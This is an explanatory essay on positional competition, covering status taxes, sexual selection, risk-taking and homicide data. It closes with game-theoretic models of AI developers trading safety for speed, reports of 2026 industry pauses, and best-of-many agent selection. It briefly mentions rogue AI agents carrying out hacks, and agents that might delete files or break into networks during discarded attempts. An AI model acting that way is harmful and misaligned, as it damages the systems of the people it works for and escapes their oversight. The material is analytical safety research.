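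The bank experiment gives this objection some support. Employees worked harder when they learned that managers earned more, especially if the managers were only a few promotions above them. Learning about positions they could not hope to reach had almost no effect. Lazear and Rosen expected a large salary at the top to motivate junior staff in this way. However, a firm can adjust its prizes until the extra work is worth what it costs, and no one does this for competition between neighbours. The increase in hours and emails also shows only that people did more work, not that the work led to discoveries or benefited anyone outside the bank.

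### Taxes, caps and flatter prizes

In *Are Positional Externalities Different?*, Robert Frank proposes a tax modelled on pollution charges. In his example, each neighbour who buys a better car makes the other 4 units worse off. A tax worth 4 units on better cars would lead both neighbours to return to working 40 hours. But a neighbour who got 3.5 units of comfort from the car would still buy it, and the government could use the tax to compensate the other. A cap on working hours would also end the competition, but it would prevent that neighbour from buying a car that was worth more to her than the lost leisure.

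Frank argues that losing position often causes large, tangible economic costs as well as bad feelings, and that the people affected are poorly placed to avoid them. This is his reply to critics who may say that governments should not tax people to spare others from envy. A family that loses a place at a good school supports his argument well. The bankrupt Canadians support it less well, because they could have chosen not to borrow.

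A tax or cap on one good may push people to compete over another, as people in *Status Pivoting* did. Frank has elsewhere advocated a progressive tax on all consumption, which avoids this problem but also taxes things people want for their own sake. The benefits also depend on people's motives. In *Cardinal Sins?*, the best pattern of consumption leaves everyone better off than competition does if people are rivalrous, but it leaves the rich worse off if people dislike inequality itself.

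Making the rewards for rank more equal reduces the reason to compete. In the status-spending example, the value of a person's consumption is multiplied by a number from 0 to 1, depending on her rank. If the multiplier ranged only from 0.25 to 0.75, the person with an income of 60 would spend 20 on status instead of 40. Even the richest person would be better off, because the money she saved would more than make up for her smaller reward. Narrowing incomes while leaving the rewards unchanged intensifies competition. In Hopkins's earlier model, who gambles also depends on whether the inequality is in wealth or in rewards.

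Making prizes more equal can also discourage useful work, since the bank's employees worked less hard when they thought their managers earned less. And it may do little for people who are bothered by their rank itself. If the University of California had halved every pay gap within a department, the same people would still have been in the lowest-paid quarter.

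## Reproductive inequality and sex differences in risk-taking

Most evolutionary models of gambling are about males, such as men who need a certain income to marry or seals that fight over a beach. The models assume that males gain more than females from outranking their rivals, an idea strongly influenced by an experiment on fruit flies.

Angus Bateman reported in 1948 that male flies left more offspring the more females they mated with, while females gained nothing from extra mates. He argued that eggs take more resources to produce than sperm, so a female's number of offspring is limited by how many eggs she can produce, and a male's by how many females he can mate with. Robert Trivers later extended the argument to care after fertilization, such as feeding and defending the young (Brown, Laland and Borgerhoff Mulder, 2009, *Bateman's principles and human sex roles*). The sex that invests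 less in offspring competes for the sex that invests more. Males are usually the ones that compete, but females should compete harder in species where fathers provide most of the care.

Suppose a female can raise four young a year whether she has one mate or five, and a male fathers all the young of each of his mates. An animal can either settle for one mate or gamble on a one-in-four chance of five mates, ending up with none if it loses. A male averages 4 young if he settles and 5 if he gambles, while a female averages 4 if she settles and 1 if she gambles.

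If a male's offspring increase linearly with his number of mates, he should be indifferent between one certain mate and a one-in-five chance of five, because both give the same expected number of offspring. Bateman's argument therefore implies that males are less cautious than females, but not that they prefer risk. Males would prefer risk only if their number of mates rose at an increasing rate with whatever they stake, such as strength, wealth or rank.

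Bateman's data support his argument poorly. Snyder and Gowaty (2007) concluded that his results were unreliable and that the inequality he observed was similar to what random mating would produce. If 100 females each pick one of 100 males at random, about 37 males get no mate and about 8 get three or more, even though no male is better than another. *Bateman's Data*, a later reanalysis of his handwritten laboratory notes, finds his data inconsistent with his principles. However, according to *Bateman's Principles and the Study of Evolutionary Demography*, much evidence from other animals, including humans, supports his argument.

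### Elephant seals

Reproduction among male northern elephant seals is close to winner-take-all. In *Elephant Seals*, Le Boeuf and Laws (1994) describe how males weighing up to 2,300 kilograms fight for rank. The top male stays among the females and keeps other males away. At Año Nuevo in California, as few as 5 of 180 males accounted for up to 92 per cent of the matings observed in a season.

Mating success is even more unequal over a lifetime. Of 91 male pups, 72 died before breeding age and 11 of the survivors never mated. The three most successful males inseminated an estimated 121, 97 and 63 females, and five others inseminated 69 between them. Three of the 91 pups therefore had 80 per cent of the mates. These figures count females inseminated, and genetic paternity tests might give a somewhat different distribution.

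A fully grown male with no prospect of mating loses little by fighting. But males do not reach high rank until they are at least eight, and they live to 14 at most. A five-year-old that risks its life in a fight could therefore lose all its best years for a rank it is unlikely to win. Even in this species, selection could favour caution in young males and boldness later.

Reproduction is also very unequal among female elephant seals. In a study of 7,735 females at Año Nuevo, the 6 per cent that had ten or more pups produced 55 per cent of all pups (UC Santa Cruz, 2019). These females had many pups because they lived a long time, so this kind of inequality should favour avoiding danger.

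### How unequal human reproduction is

Brown and colleagues collected data on the number of children that men and women had in 18 populations. Overall, the number varied more among men than among women, but the ratio of men's variance to women's ranged from 0.79 to 4.75. The table shows six of the populations.

| Population | Marriage system | Men's average (variance) | Women's average (variance) | Ratio of variances | Ratio adjusted for averages |
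|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, 1745–1900 | Monogamy | 3.4 (6.0) | 3.5 (7.6) | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Sweden, 1825–1896 | Monogamy | 2.1 (11.5) | 2.4 (9.7) | 1.18 | 1.55 |
| Xavante, Brazil | Polygyny | 3.6 (12.1) | 3.6 (3.9) | 3.10 | 3.10 |
| Kipsigis, Kenya | Polygyny | 10.9 (24.4) | 6.6 (5.9) | 4.18 | 1.52 |
| Ache, Paraguay | Serial monogamy | 6.4 (15.1) | 7.8 (3.6) | 4.22 | 6.23 |
| Dogon, Mali | Polygyny | 6.1 (10.7) | 3.2 (2.3) | 4.75 | 1.28 |

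The adjustment in the last column divides each variance by the square of the average, which is the usual way to compare groups with different averages. It changes the Dogon ratio a lot because Dogon men averaged nearly twice as many children as Dogon women. That difference is impossible in a closed population with equal numbers of each sex, since every child has one father and one mother, so part of the high unadjusted ratio reflects who was in the sample. Brown and colleagues use a milder adjustment, which gives a ratio of about 2.5 for both the Dogon and the Kipsigis.

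Among the 19 male elephant seals that reached breeding age, the variance in number of mates divided by the square of the average was about 3.5. The same measure for number of children was 0.3 among Dogon men and 0.9 among Xavante men. Among the Swedes it was 2.6 for men and 1.7 for women, so reproduction can be quite unequal in both sexes even under monogamy.

*Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals* (Ross, Hooper and colleagues, 2023) is a much larger comparison, using records of 80,223 people in 90 societies and data on 49 other mammal species. Its measure of inequality allows for differences in age and average family size. On average, reproduction was more equal among men than among males of other mammal species, and the sex difference in inequality was smaller, though humans were still within the mammalian range.

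Men's reproduction was not clearly more equal in societies that required monogamy than in those where polygyny was common. The sex difference in reproductive inequality was smaller under monogamy, largely because women's reproduction was more unequal there. However, in 19 societies with more detailed data, inequality among men increased with the share of women who had co-wives.

In *Means, variances, and ranges in reproductive success*, Betzig (2012) reports that reproductive inequality among men rose as societies settled down. The gap between the men with the fewest and the most children reached 15 or 16 children among hunter-gatherers and 80 or 85 among people who herded animals or kept gardens. In the first civilizations, emperors fathered hundreds of children. Ross and colleagues, by contrast, found that reproductive inequality varied little with how people got their food.

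The two findings may be compatible, because a few men can greatly affect the range and the variance. Suppose 10,000 men average four children each, with a variance of 8. If one of them becomes an emperor and has 500 children, the variance rises to about 33, although the other 9,999 have as many children as before. His success would give them a reason to gamble only if a gamble could make one of them emperor, which was unlikely for a farmer where the emperor's son inherited the throne.

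### Why several wives need not favour gambling

Ross and colleagues suggest that human reproduction is relatively equal partly because children need care from both parents. In their model, a father can pass good genes to every child in full, but he has to divide his land, food and time among them.

Suppose a man's wives share his wealth equally, and the number of children each wife raises is proportional to her share raised to the power μ. Taking a second wife then multiplies his total number of children by 2^(1−μ). He has 74 per cent more children if μ is 0.2, when wealth matters little, but only 7 per cent more if μ is 0.9, because each wife then raises barely half as many as a sole wife would.

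Under the same formula, a man with one wife should refuse fair gambles, because his number of children is proportional to his wealth raised to the power μ, which is a concave function. If he instead gains wives in proportion to his wealth, the wealth per wife stays the same. His number of children then rises linearly with his wealth, and he should be indifferent to fair gambles. Polygyny would favour gambling only near a threshold, such as the wealth he needs to attract a first or second wife, or if his numbers of wives and children increased faster than his wealth.

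Brown and colleagues note that if co-wives produce more food by working together, each additional wife may add more children than the last. But they point out that polygyny is rare in about half of the societies that allow it, so the concave relationship that comes with a single wife applies to most men there.

### Men's status and number of children

In 2016 Christopher von Rueden and Adrian Jaeggi combined studies of 33 non-industrial societies and found that higher-status men had greater reproductive success. The correlation was about 0.19, so status accounted for roughly 4 per cent of the variation. Ross and colleagues note that the relationship is much weaker than in many other primates.

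Men can also gain status without taking large risks. *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project* reports that among forager-farmers in Bolivia, both prestige and dominance (the ability to win fights) were associated with having more children within marriage. Prestigious men also lost fewer children and married women who started having children earlier. Their prestige came from leadership, public speaking, hunting and skill in dealing with markets and towns. *Polygyny without wealth* finds that among BaYaka foragers in central Africa, men with several wives had more living children for their age. Men who were more popular in a gift-giving game were more likely to have several wives.

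Having more partners does not always mean having more children. Brown and colleagues cite a British study in which richer men had more children but not more wives. Among the Pimbwe of Tanzania, men with more partners had fewer children, whereas women with three or more husbands had more than other women. *Unpacking mating success and testing Bateman's principles in a human population* finds a similar pattern. Among people who spent the same total time married, having more spouses was associated with more children for women and fewer for men.

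Even a positive relationship between number of mates and number of offspring can be misleading. In simulations, *Diagnosing confounded Bateman gradients* (2025) finds that the relationship looks steeper if the males with the most mates also mate with the females that have the most eggs. These males would have more offspring than other males even with the same number of mates. A similar problem would arise in a human study if rich men had more wives and their children were also better fed.

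### Homicide and age

Deaths in fights are some of the best evidence of dangerous competition. In *Competitiveness, risk taking, and violence*, Wilson and Daly reviewed Detroit's 1972 homicides. The killers and victims tended to be alike, and were often young, single, unemployed men. Many of the killings began as spontaneous disputes over status or respect.

Wilson and Daly argue that sexual selection should make people most willing to take such risks if they belong to the age and sex that faced the most intense reproductive competition in the past, or if they are likely to end up without children. The desperate gamblers in Hopkins's model are in a similar position, because they can expect only the worst rewards.

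The National Academies' *Understanding and Preventing Violence, Volume 2* (1994) summarizes how rates of killing unrelated people of the same sex vary with age. The rate for men rises steeply at ages 15 to 19, does not fall until the early forties, and stays well above women's until at least the early fifties. The rate for women hardly changes with age, apart from a slight rise in the early twenties.

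More recent figures for victims show a similar pattern, though they also include killings by relatives and by the opposite sex. In Statistics Canada's *Characteristics of homicides against adults, Canada, 2004 to 2008*, male victims outnumber female victims five to one at ages 18 to 24 and about two to one at ages 45 to 54.

Young men are also less likely to be married, which could explain the effect of age. Wilson and Daly's later paper, *Killing the competition*, tested this by analyzing married and unmarried men separately. Marital status was associated with the likelihood of killing an unrelated man, but a strong effect of age remained in both groups. Wilson and Daly conclude that selection has made men most competitive as young adults. However, young men also differ from older men in how much they drink, where they spend their evenings and whom they meet there, so the age pattern does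 not prove that young men inherited a tendency to fight.

Homicide records also leave out the benefits of fighting. Suppose a man who never backs down averages 4.2 children if he survives and a man who avoids fights averages 4. If fighting adds a 3 per cent chance of dying childless, the fighter averages 4.07 and selection favours him. At 6 per cent he averages 3.95, and selection favours avoiding fights.

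### Gambles and tournaments in the laboratory

Sex differences are much smaller in most other kinds of risk-taking. James Byrnes, David Miller and William Schafer combined 150 studies in 1999 and found that males took significantly more risks in 14 of 16 categories, but the average difference was 0.13 standard deviations. If risk-taking is normally distributed, a randomly chosen man takes more risk than a randomly chosen woman about 54 per cent of the time.

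In 2016 Antonio Filippin and Paolo Crosetto pooled data on about 7,000 people from 54 experiments that used the same task, a series of choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. Fewer than one in ten of these experiments had found a significant sex difference on its own, but in the pooled data women were more cautious than men by about a sixth of a standard deviation. Filippin and Crosetto also found that sex differences were more common in tasks that offered a guaranteed payment as an option.

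A difference this small cannot explain why men commit so many more homicides than women. Even among people more than three standard deviations above the average in risk-taking, it would make men outnumber women by only about 1.7 to 1. *A Review of the Research Literature on the Socio-Economic Contributors to Homicide* gives Canadian figures in which males committed 89 per cent of homicides, or about eight for every one by a female. Most of the sex difference in homicide must have other causes, such as physical strength, anger or attitudes to physical danger that lotteries do not measure.

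The sexes differ more in their willingness to compete. In an experiment that Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund published in 2007, 40 men and 40 women added up two-digit numbers for five minutes. They could take 50 cents for each correct answer or enter a tournament, which paid $2 per correct answer to the best of four people and nothing to the others. Someone with a one-in-four chance of winning would earn the same on average from either option. Men and women solved about the same number of problems, but 73 per cent of the men entered the tournament, compared with 35 per cent of the women.

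Niederle and Vesterlund found that men's greater overconfidence explained part of the sex difference in choosing to compete, and that attitudes to risk explained little of it. A man who wrongly believes he has an even chance of winning expects to double his pay by entering, so he may enter even if he dislikes risk. Selection for competitiveness might work by making men overestimate their chances, without changing how they feel about known odds. Men could also learn this confidence from being praised for winning.

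### Comparisons between societies

If men's greater competitiveness were inborn and did not depend on upbringing, men would compete more than women in every society. Uri Gneezy, Kenneth Leonard and John List tested this in 2009 among the Maasai of Tanzania, a patriarchal society, and the Khasi of India, who pass property through women. Participants threw tennis balls into a bucket and chose between a fixed payment for each success and a higher rate paid only if they beat an opponent.

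Among the Maasai, 50 per cent of men and 26 per cent of women chose to compete, compared with 39 per cent of men and 54 per cent of women among the Khasi. This suggests that upbringing or social position can remove men's greater willingness to compete, and perhaps reverse it. But the two societies differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that inheritance through women was the cause.

In 2018, Armin Falk and Johannes Hermle used data from Falk and colleagues' 76-country survey and found that sex differences in preferences, including willingness to take risks, were larger in richer countries and in those where men and women were more equal. This is hard to explain if the differences come mainly from unequal opportunities. Falk and Hermle suggest that people with more resources and freedom can express their preferences more fully.

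The survey also counts against the idea that men adjust their risk-taking to the amount of polygyny around them. All nine market-based societies in Ross and colleagues' data required monogamy, as rich countries generally do. If men took more risks wherever a few men could win many wives, the sex difference should be smaller in rich countries. Men could still have inherited a fixed tendency from a more polygynous past, but that would not explain which countries have the largest differences today.

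### Tests of the link with mating

*Stronger net selection on males across animals* examines whether inequality in reproduction is a good guide to the inherited differences that selection needs. It compares the total variation in individuals' reproductive success with the part that was genetic. Across studies, differences in total variation explained only about 3 per cent of the differences in genetic variation for males and 1 per cent for females. The relationship was still weak after adjusting for how closely related the species were. It was much stronger for lifespan. Very unequal reproduction may therefore reflect mostly luck or circumstances, even if selection on males is stronger overall, as the title states.

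Several studies reported that thoughts of mating, prompted by pictures of attractive women or romantic stories, made men take more risks. David Shanks and colleagues reviewed this work in 2015 and found strong signs that researchers had published only successful results or had analysed their data in ways that favoured such results. They then ran eight experiments with more than 1,600 participants, and none reproduced the effects.

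*The Effectiveness of Mating Induction on Men's Financial Risk-Taking* proposes that mating cues affect financial risk-taking mainly in men who have never had a romantic relationship. Its first experiment divided 90 male students in Beijing between a mating cue and a control condition. If half the men in each condition had been in a relationship, each of the four groups would have about 23 men. Comparing two groups of that size would detect an effect of half a standard deviation only about 40% of the time. The proposal might explain why effects appear in some samples and not others, but it needs a larger test with the analysis fixed in advance.

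These failures undermine what had seemed to be direct evidence that mating motives cause men to take risks, but they do not rule out an inherited tendency. Looking at pictures for a few minutes may not be enough to change a man's behaviour, and natural selection could have made men bolder at all times instead of only when they think about women.

Where men outnumber women, the lowest-ranked men have worse marriage prospects and so have a reason to take risks, as in the marriage-based explanation of last-place aversion. In 2013 Lena Edlund and colleagues compared Chinese provinces over time and found that a 1 per cent rise in the ratio of young men to young women was associated with a rise in crime of about 3.4 per cent.

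Ryan Schacht and colleagues reported the opposite pattern in the United States in 2016, with violence and other crime more common in counties where men were scarce. They argue that men put more effort into pursuing several women when partners are easy to find, and commit to one when women are scarce. Because an evolutionary account can explain either pattern, neither finding strongly supports it. The same problem arises with the conflicting laboratory results on gains and losses.

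The American pattern may also arise simply because violent counties lose men to prison and early death. This cannot explain the Chinese result, since parents' preference for sons had largely determined the sex ratio many years before the crimes. The Chinese study is therefore better evidence that a shortage of women changes how men behave. But unmarried men may commit more crimes because they have no family that depends on them or restrains them, and crime rates cannot show whether these men would also accept a fair gamble for a higher rank.

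## What winner-take-all competition favours among AI developers and agents

When a weightlifter attempts too much and fails, a rival takes the medal, but a company that builds a powerful AI system without enough safety work could cause a disaster that leaves no prize for anyone and harms people outside the contest. Researchers have therefore built several models of races in which one competitor's gamble can ruin all of them.

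### Trading safety for a better chance of winning

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

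A team's utility is 1 if its own system works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's system works, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know that their capabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, and enmity is 0.5. In equilibrium, the stronger team's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, or 0.6, which gives it a score of 0.3. The weaker team could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, for an expected utility of just under 0.3. If it lets the stronger team win, it has a 60 per cent chance of a utility of 0.5, for an expected utility of 0.3. It therefore gains nothing by cutting further.

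The chance of disaster is 40 per cent. If enmity were 1, the stronger team would choose a safety of 0.3, and the chance of disaster would rise to 70 per cent. The stronger team would also have won if both teams had chosen complete safety, so competition leaves the order unchanged, as it did for the neighbours who worked longer for better cars, but here it also creates a risk of disaster.

The table averages over all possible capabilities using Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. A higher μ means skill matters more and cutting safety helps less.

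| Case | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5 instead of 1 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams instead of two | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1 instead of 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, lower enmity between teams never increases the risk, but adding teams usually does. Information about capability can be dangerous because a team that knows a rival is close behind cuts its safety precautions almost to zero, whereas a team that does not know how close the race is has less reason to do so.

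Adding teams can reduce the risk if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With μ at 10 and enmity at 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent. If every team knows all the capabilities, the same change raises it from 10 to 22 per cent.

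### Disasters that fall on everyone

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues assume a disaster affects all the teams equally. A shared disaster can deter a competitor less than one that would harm only that competitor.

Suppose two companies have equal shares of a market, and one takes a gamble that could halve its business. If the gamble fails and hurts only that company, its share falls to a third. If the failure also halves the rival's business, each company still has half the market. A company that cared only about its share would ignore the shared risk. Equally shared losses don't affect selection on relative fitness either. Applying this to AI companies is an inference from the evolutionary models, and real companies also care about absolute losses.

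Caution also achieves less if a rival will take the risk anyway. Suppose the first company to release a system wins the whole prize, and the release carries a 10 per cent chance of disaster whichever company goes first. If a rival is about to release, a company that waits loses the prize and still faces the same 10 per cent chance of disaster. Releasing first is therefore better for the company, however terrible the disaster would be. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model with a similar result, in which players race as if the risk did not exist.

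*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the idea that racing is best whatever a rival does, arguing that racing increases various risks and makes opponents more likely to race. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) In the example, if the rival would hold back as long as the company did, releasing first would raise the chance of disaster from zero to 10 per cent, and the size of the disaster would matter again.

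In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyse when two rival companies would permanently stop advancing their technology. Each company's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The chance of a disaster that ends both companies' profits depends on the level of the more advanced technology.

Suppose another month of development would raise a company's profits by 3 per cent if its rival stopped. If that month carries a 1 per cent chance of disaster, the company should continue even if its rival stops. If the chance is 4 per cent, the company prefers to stop as long as its rival does too. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each company can immediately see the other stop, neither continues past the point where the chance of disaster equals the percentage gain in profits.

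They also prove that competing companies take the technology at least as far as a monopolist would. In both cases, the stopping point depends only on profits, so a company that also counted harm to the public would want to stop earlier.

If companies are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, both may keep racing until disaster strikes, because neither wants to stop first when the other would not respond in time. They also race to disaster if each has too little trust that its rival is rational enough to stop. Faster detection can make matters worse, because each company then loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first.

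Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information usually increases danger, while Fudenberg and Koh find that it can prevent disaster. The conclusions are compatible because they concern different kinds of information. A company has a reason to hurry if it learns that a rival is close behind, and a reason to stop if it learns that the rival has stopped.

### Laggards, leaders and imitators

In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe model two states that can use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. A more powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning the race but is also more likely to cause a disaster for both.

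Suppose a state that has fallen behind will certainly lose if it waits. Its utility is 0 if it wins, −e if it loses and −1 after a disaster, where e is its enmity. A rushed attempt has a 30 per cent chance of winning and a 20 per cent chance of disaster, so its expected utility is −0.2 − 0.5e. Rushing is therefore better than waiting if e is above 0.4. If poor technology reduces the chance of winning to 5 per cent and the chance of disaster stays the same, rushing is better only if e is above 0.8.

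Stafford and his coauthors find that a capable and very hostile laggard will risk causing a disaster, just as trailing competitors take risks in many contests. If it catches up, the danger falls because it can use an equally powerful AI that it understands better. A less hostile or less capable laggard waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. The leader may also take more risk to win before the laggard causes a disaster, whereas the leader in an ordinary tournament usually has reason to play safe.

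The two models can give different predictions for close races between bitter rivals. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with full information, safety falls to zero as the stronger team's lead disappears. Stafford and colleagues find that a close race can be safer than one with a desperate laggard, because competitors in their model can wait and learn. Which prediction fits AI better depends partly on whether waiting makes the technology safer.

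Stafford and his coauthors also find that safety research can backfire. For example, two states might both refuse to use a system with a 25 per cent chance of disaster. If research lowered the chance to 15 per cent, both might start using it.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory to study developers who imitate more successful ones. Safe developers take precautions. Unsafe developers skip them and progress faster, but a disaster can wipe out their earnings. A third type starts safely and then copies its rival's previous choice.

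Suppose unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and half of their projects end in disaster. The winner gets a prize of 100, large enough to make other income unimportant, and two developers who finish together share it. The table shows average earnings over the time a safe project takes.

| Developer | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 75 | 37.5 |

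With this speed advantage, developers' individual and collective interests conflict when the chance of disaster is between 33 and 78 per cent. Unsafe developers then earn more whether their rival is safe or unsafe, so imitation spreads their strategy, although everyone would earn more if all were safe. Above that range, imitation favours safety. Below it, developers earn more when everyone is unsafe, so Han and colleagues warn that safety rules could reduce welfare. However, they measure welfare as the average benefit to the developers.

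Safe developers and those who copy their rivals generally do better when the final prize is far off and each step toward it brings substantial income.

Han and colleagues report that their results hold even if competitors share the damage from a disaster. But their model still lets developers learn from one another's results. A disaster that ended the industry would leave no developers to learn from one another, so selection could not correct the mistake.

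### What developers have done

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once had a policy of pausing regardless of what its rivals did. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

The company dropped this pledge in February 2026. An executive said that unilateral commitments did not make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

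The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* makes some commitments depend on the company's position relative to competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed to show that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will at least match them. It does not firmly commit to pausing when careless competitors are close behind or ahead, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

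The policy resembles the race models in two ways. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the stronger team is safer when its lead is larger, and in Han and colleagues' model, some developers are safe as long as their rivals are. But this does not show how Anthropic would behave in a close race. The old pledge may also have been less binding than it looked. The post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by someone who pushed for the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise it.

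Voluntary pauses continued, although the newsletter Transformer headlined an issue that week *The end of voluntary pauses*. Anthropic paused some training after hacks by rogue AI agents (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved a planned release after internal safety tests.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would delay the initial training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he said that the company wanted stronger safeguards and that no safety incident had caused the delay. Smaller research projects continued.

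These delays are evidence against the simplest model of the race, in which no company ever gives up speed for safety. They fit better with Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which companies may prefer to stop if their rivals do. Fudenberg and Koh cite an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 about whether Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, would support a pause that all his rivals were certain to join. He replied, "I think so," and Amodei agreed.

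Many employees also see this as a coordination problem. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Amodei called for slower development in September and that the four biggest AI companies endorsed the idea within nine hours. Huamani and Chan (2026) note in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that competition, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump were obstacles to a coordinated effort.

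Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's call. Companies that had signed a voluntary accord at the White House did agree to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An auditor might help companies trust one another's safety claims, but these commitments do not require anyone to slow down.

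Companies may also have competitive reasons to ask for regulation. Axios reports that David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies could afford the rules and startups could not. A $20 million audit would cost 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion, but 20 per cent for a startup with revenue of $100 million. The large company might gain market share from a rule that raised its own costs, much as a spiteful individual can gain share by harming its rivals. But safety advocates also worry about small models, and a company could sincerely want a safety rule that happened to help it compete.

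Researchers cannot tell from a delay alone whether a company was responding to its rivals. A company in the lead may lose little by waiting a few weeks, and one that fears an accident may wait regardless of its position. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare the same company's decisions when it was ahead and when it was behind, as the weightlifting study did with athletes.

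### How much the winner takes

A technical lead in AI can be very short, so a company cannot count on keeping first place for long. According to Transformer's *Going in blind*, Anthropic and OpenAI released new models within an hour of each other in February 2026, and each had a credible claim to be the best in the world. This one example does not establish how long leads usually last.

The companies also appear to share the market, with the second-placed company's revenue close to that of the first. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion, and Axios reported in September that OpenAI's was close to $70 billion. Both reports relied on unnamed sources.

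Investors' willingness to finance several companies is weaker evidence that the winner will not take everything, because several companies can have high valuations during a winner-take-all race. Transformer put OpenAI's valuation at $730 billion in February, when the company raised $110 billion, and UA.News reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November. If the eventual winner would be worth $2 trillion and each company had a 40 per cent chance of winning, each would be worth $800 billion today.

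Today's revenue may also be a poor guide to the prize in the race models. In Han and colleagues' terms, it is the income from each step, while the final prize goes to whoever first reaches a decisive level of AI. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. A company that did so first might then improve its systems faster than its rivals and make a short lead permanent. If rivals could quickly copy its advances, several companies would continue to share the market.

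A company has less reason to take risks when several competitors can succeed. However, a company that expects one final winner may cut back on safety even if its rivals are earning well today, and before anyone knows whether that expectation is correct.

### Keeping the best of many attempts

Developers can run an AI agent many times on the same task and keep only the best result. This favours agents whose results vary a lot, even if they are worse on average. Suppose a steady agent averages 70 points with a standard deviation of 2, and an erratic agent averages 65 with a standard deviation of 8. The table shows the average best score if the results are independent and normally distributed.

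| Number of attempts | Steady agent's best score | Erratic agent's best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 65.0 |
| 2 | 71.1 | 69.5 |
| 10 | 73.1 | 77.3 |
| 100 | 75.0 | 85.1 |

With three or more attempts, the erratic agent has the higher average best score. But its advantage shrinks if its attempts tend to succeed or fail together, as they might if copies of the same model make the same mistakes. With a correlation of 0.75 between attempts, its average best score in 100 attempts falls from 85.1 to 75.0.

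The calculation also assumes that discarded attempts do no harm. An agent that works on real computer systems might delete files or break into a network during an attempt that the developer later discards. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of causing serious damage, 100 attempts have a 63 per cent chance of causing it at least once. A developer who looks only at the best result would miss this damage.

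Developers can also test several versions of a model and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Shivalika Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, before releasing its Llama 4 models. If 27 versions were equally good, chance alone would make the best score about two standard errors too high on average. Publishing only the best score therefore rewards luck as well as good models.

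Agents could become more willing to take risks if developers repeatedly copied the winners or trained other agents to behave like them. Selecting lucky results does not have this effect by itself. Dekel and Scotchmer assume that offspring inherit their parent's rule of choice exactly, which fits software better than animals because an exact copy of an AI model follows the same rule. If developers copied only the best of many agents, long shots could spread as they do in Dekel and Scotchmer's large groups. If developers copied agents in proportion to their scores, a long shot would spread only if it raised the average score.

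This prediction about agents is an inference from a model of animal contests. *The Leaderboard Illusion* does not test it, because that paper concerns how developers choose which scores to publish. To test it directly, researchers could train copies of one model, rewarding some in proportion to their scores and others only for finishing first. They would then offer both groups the same unfamiliar gambles, with and without a prize for rank. If the agents trained to finish first took more risk than the others only when there was a prize for rank, they would have learned to respond to contests. If they also took more risk without one, the training would have given them a general taste for gambling.
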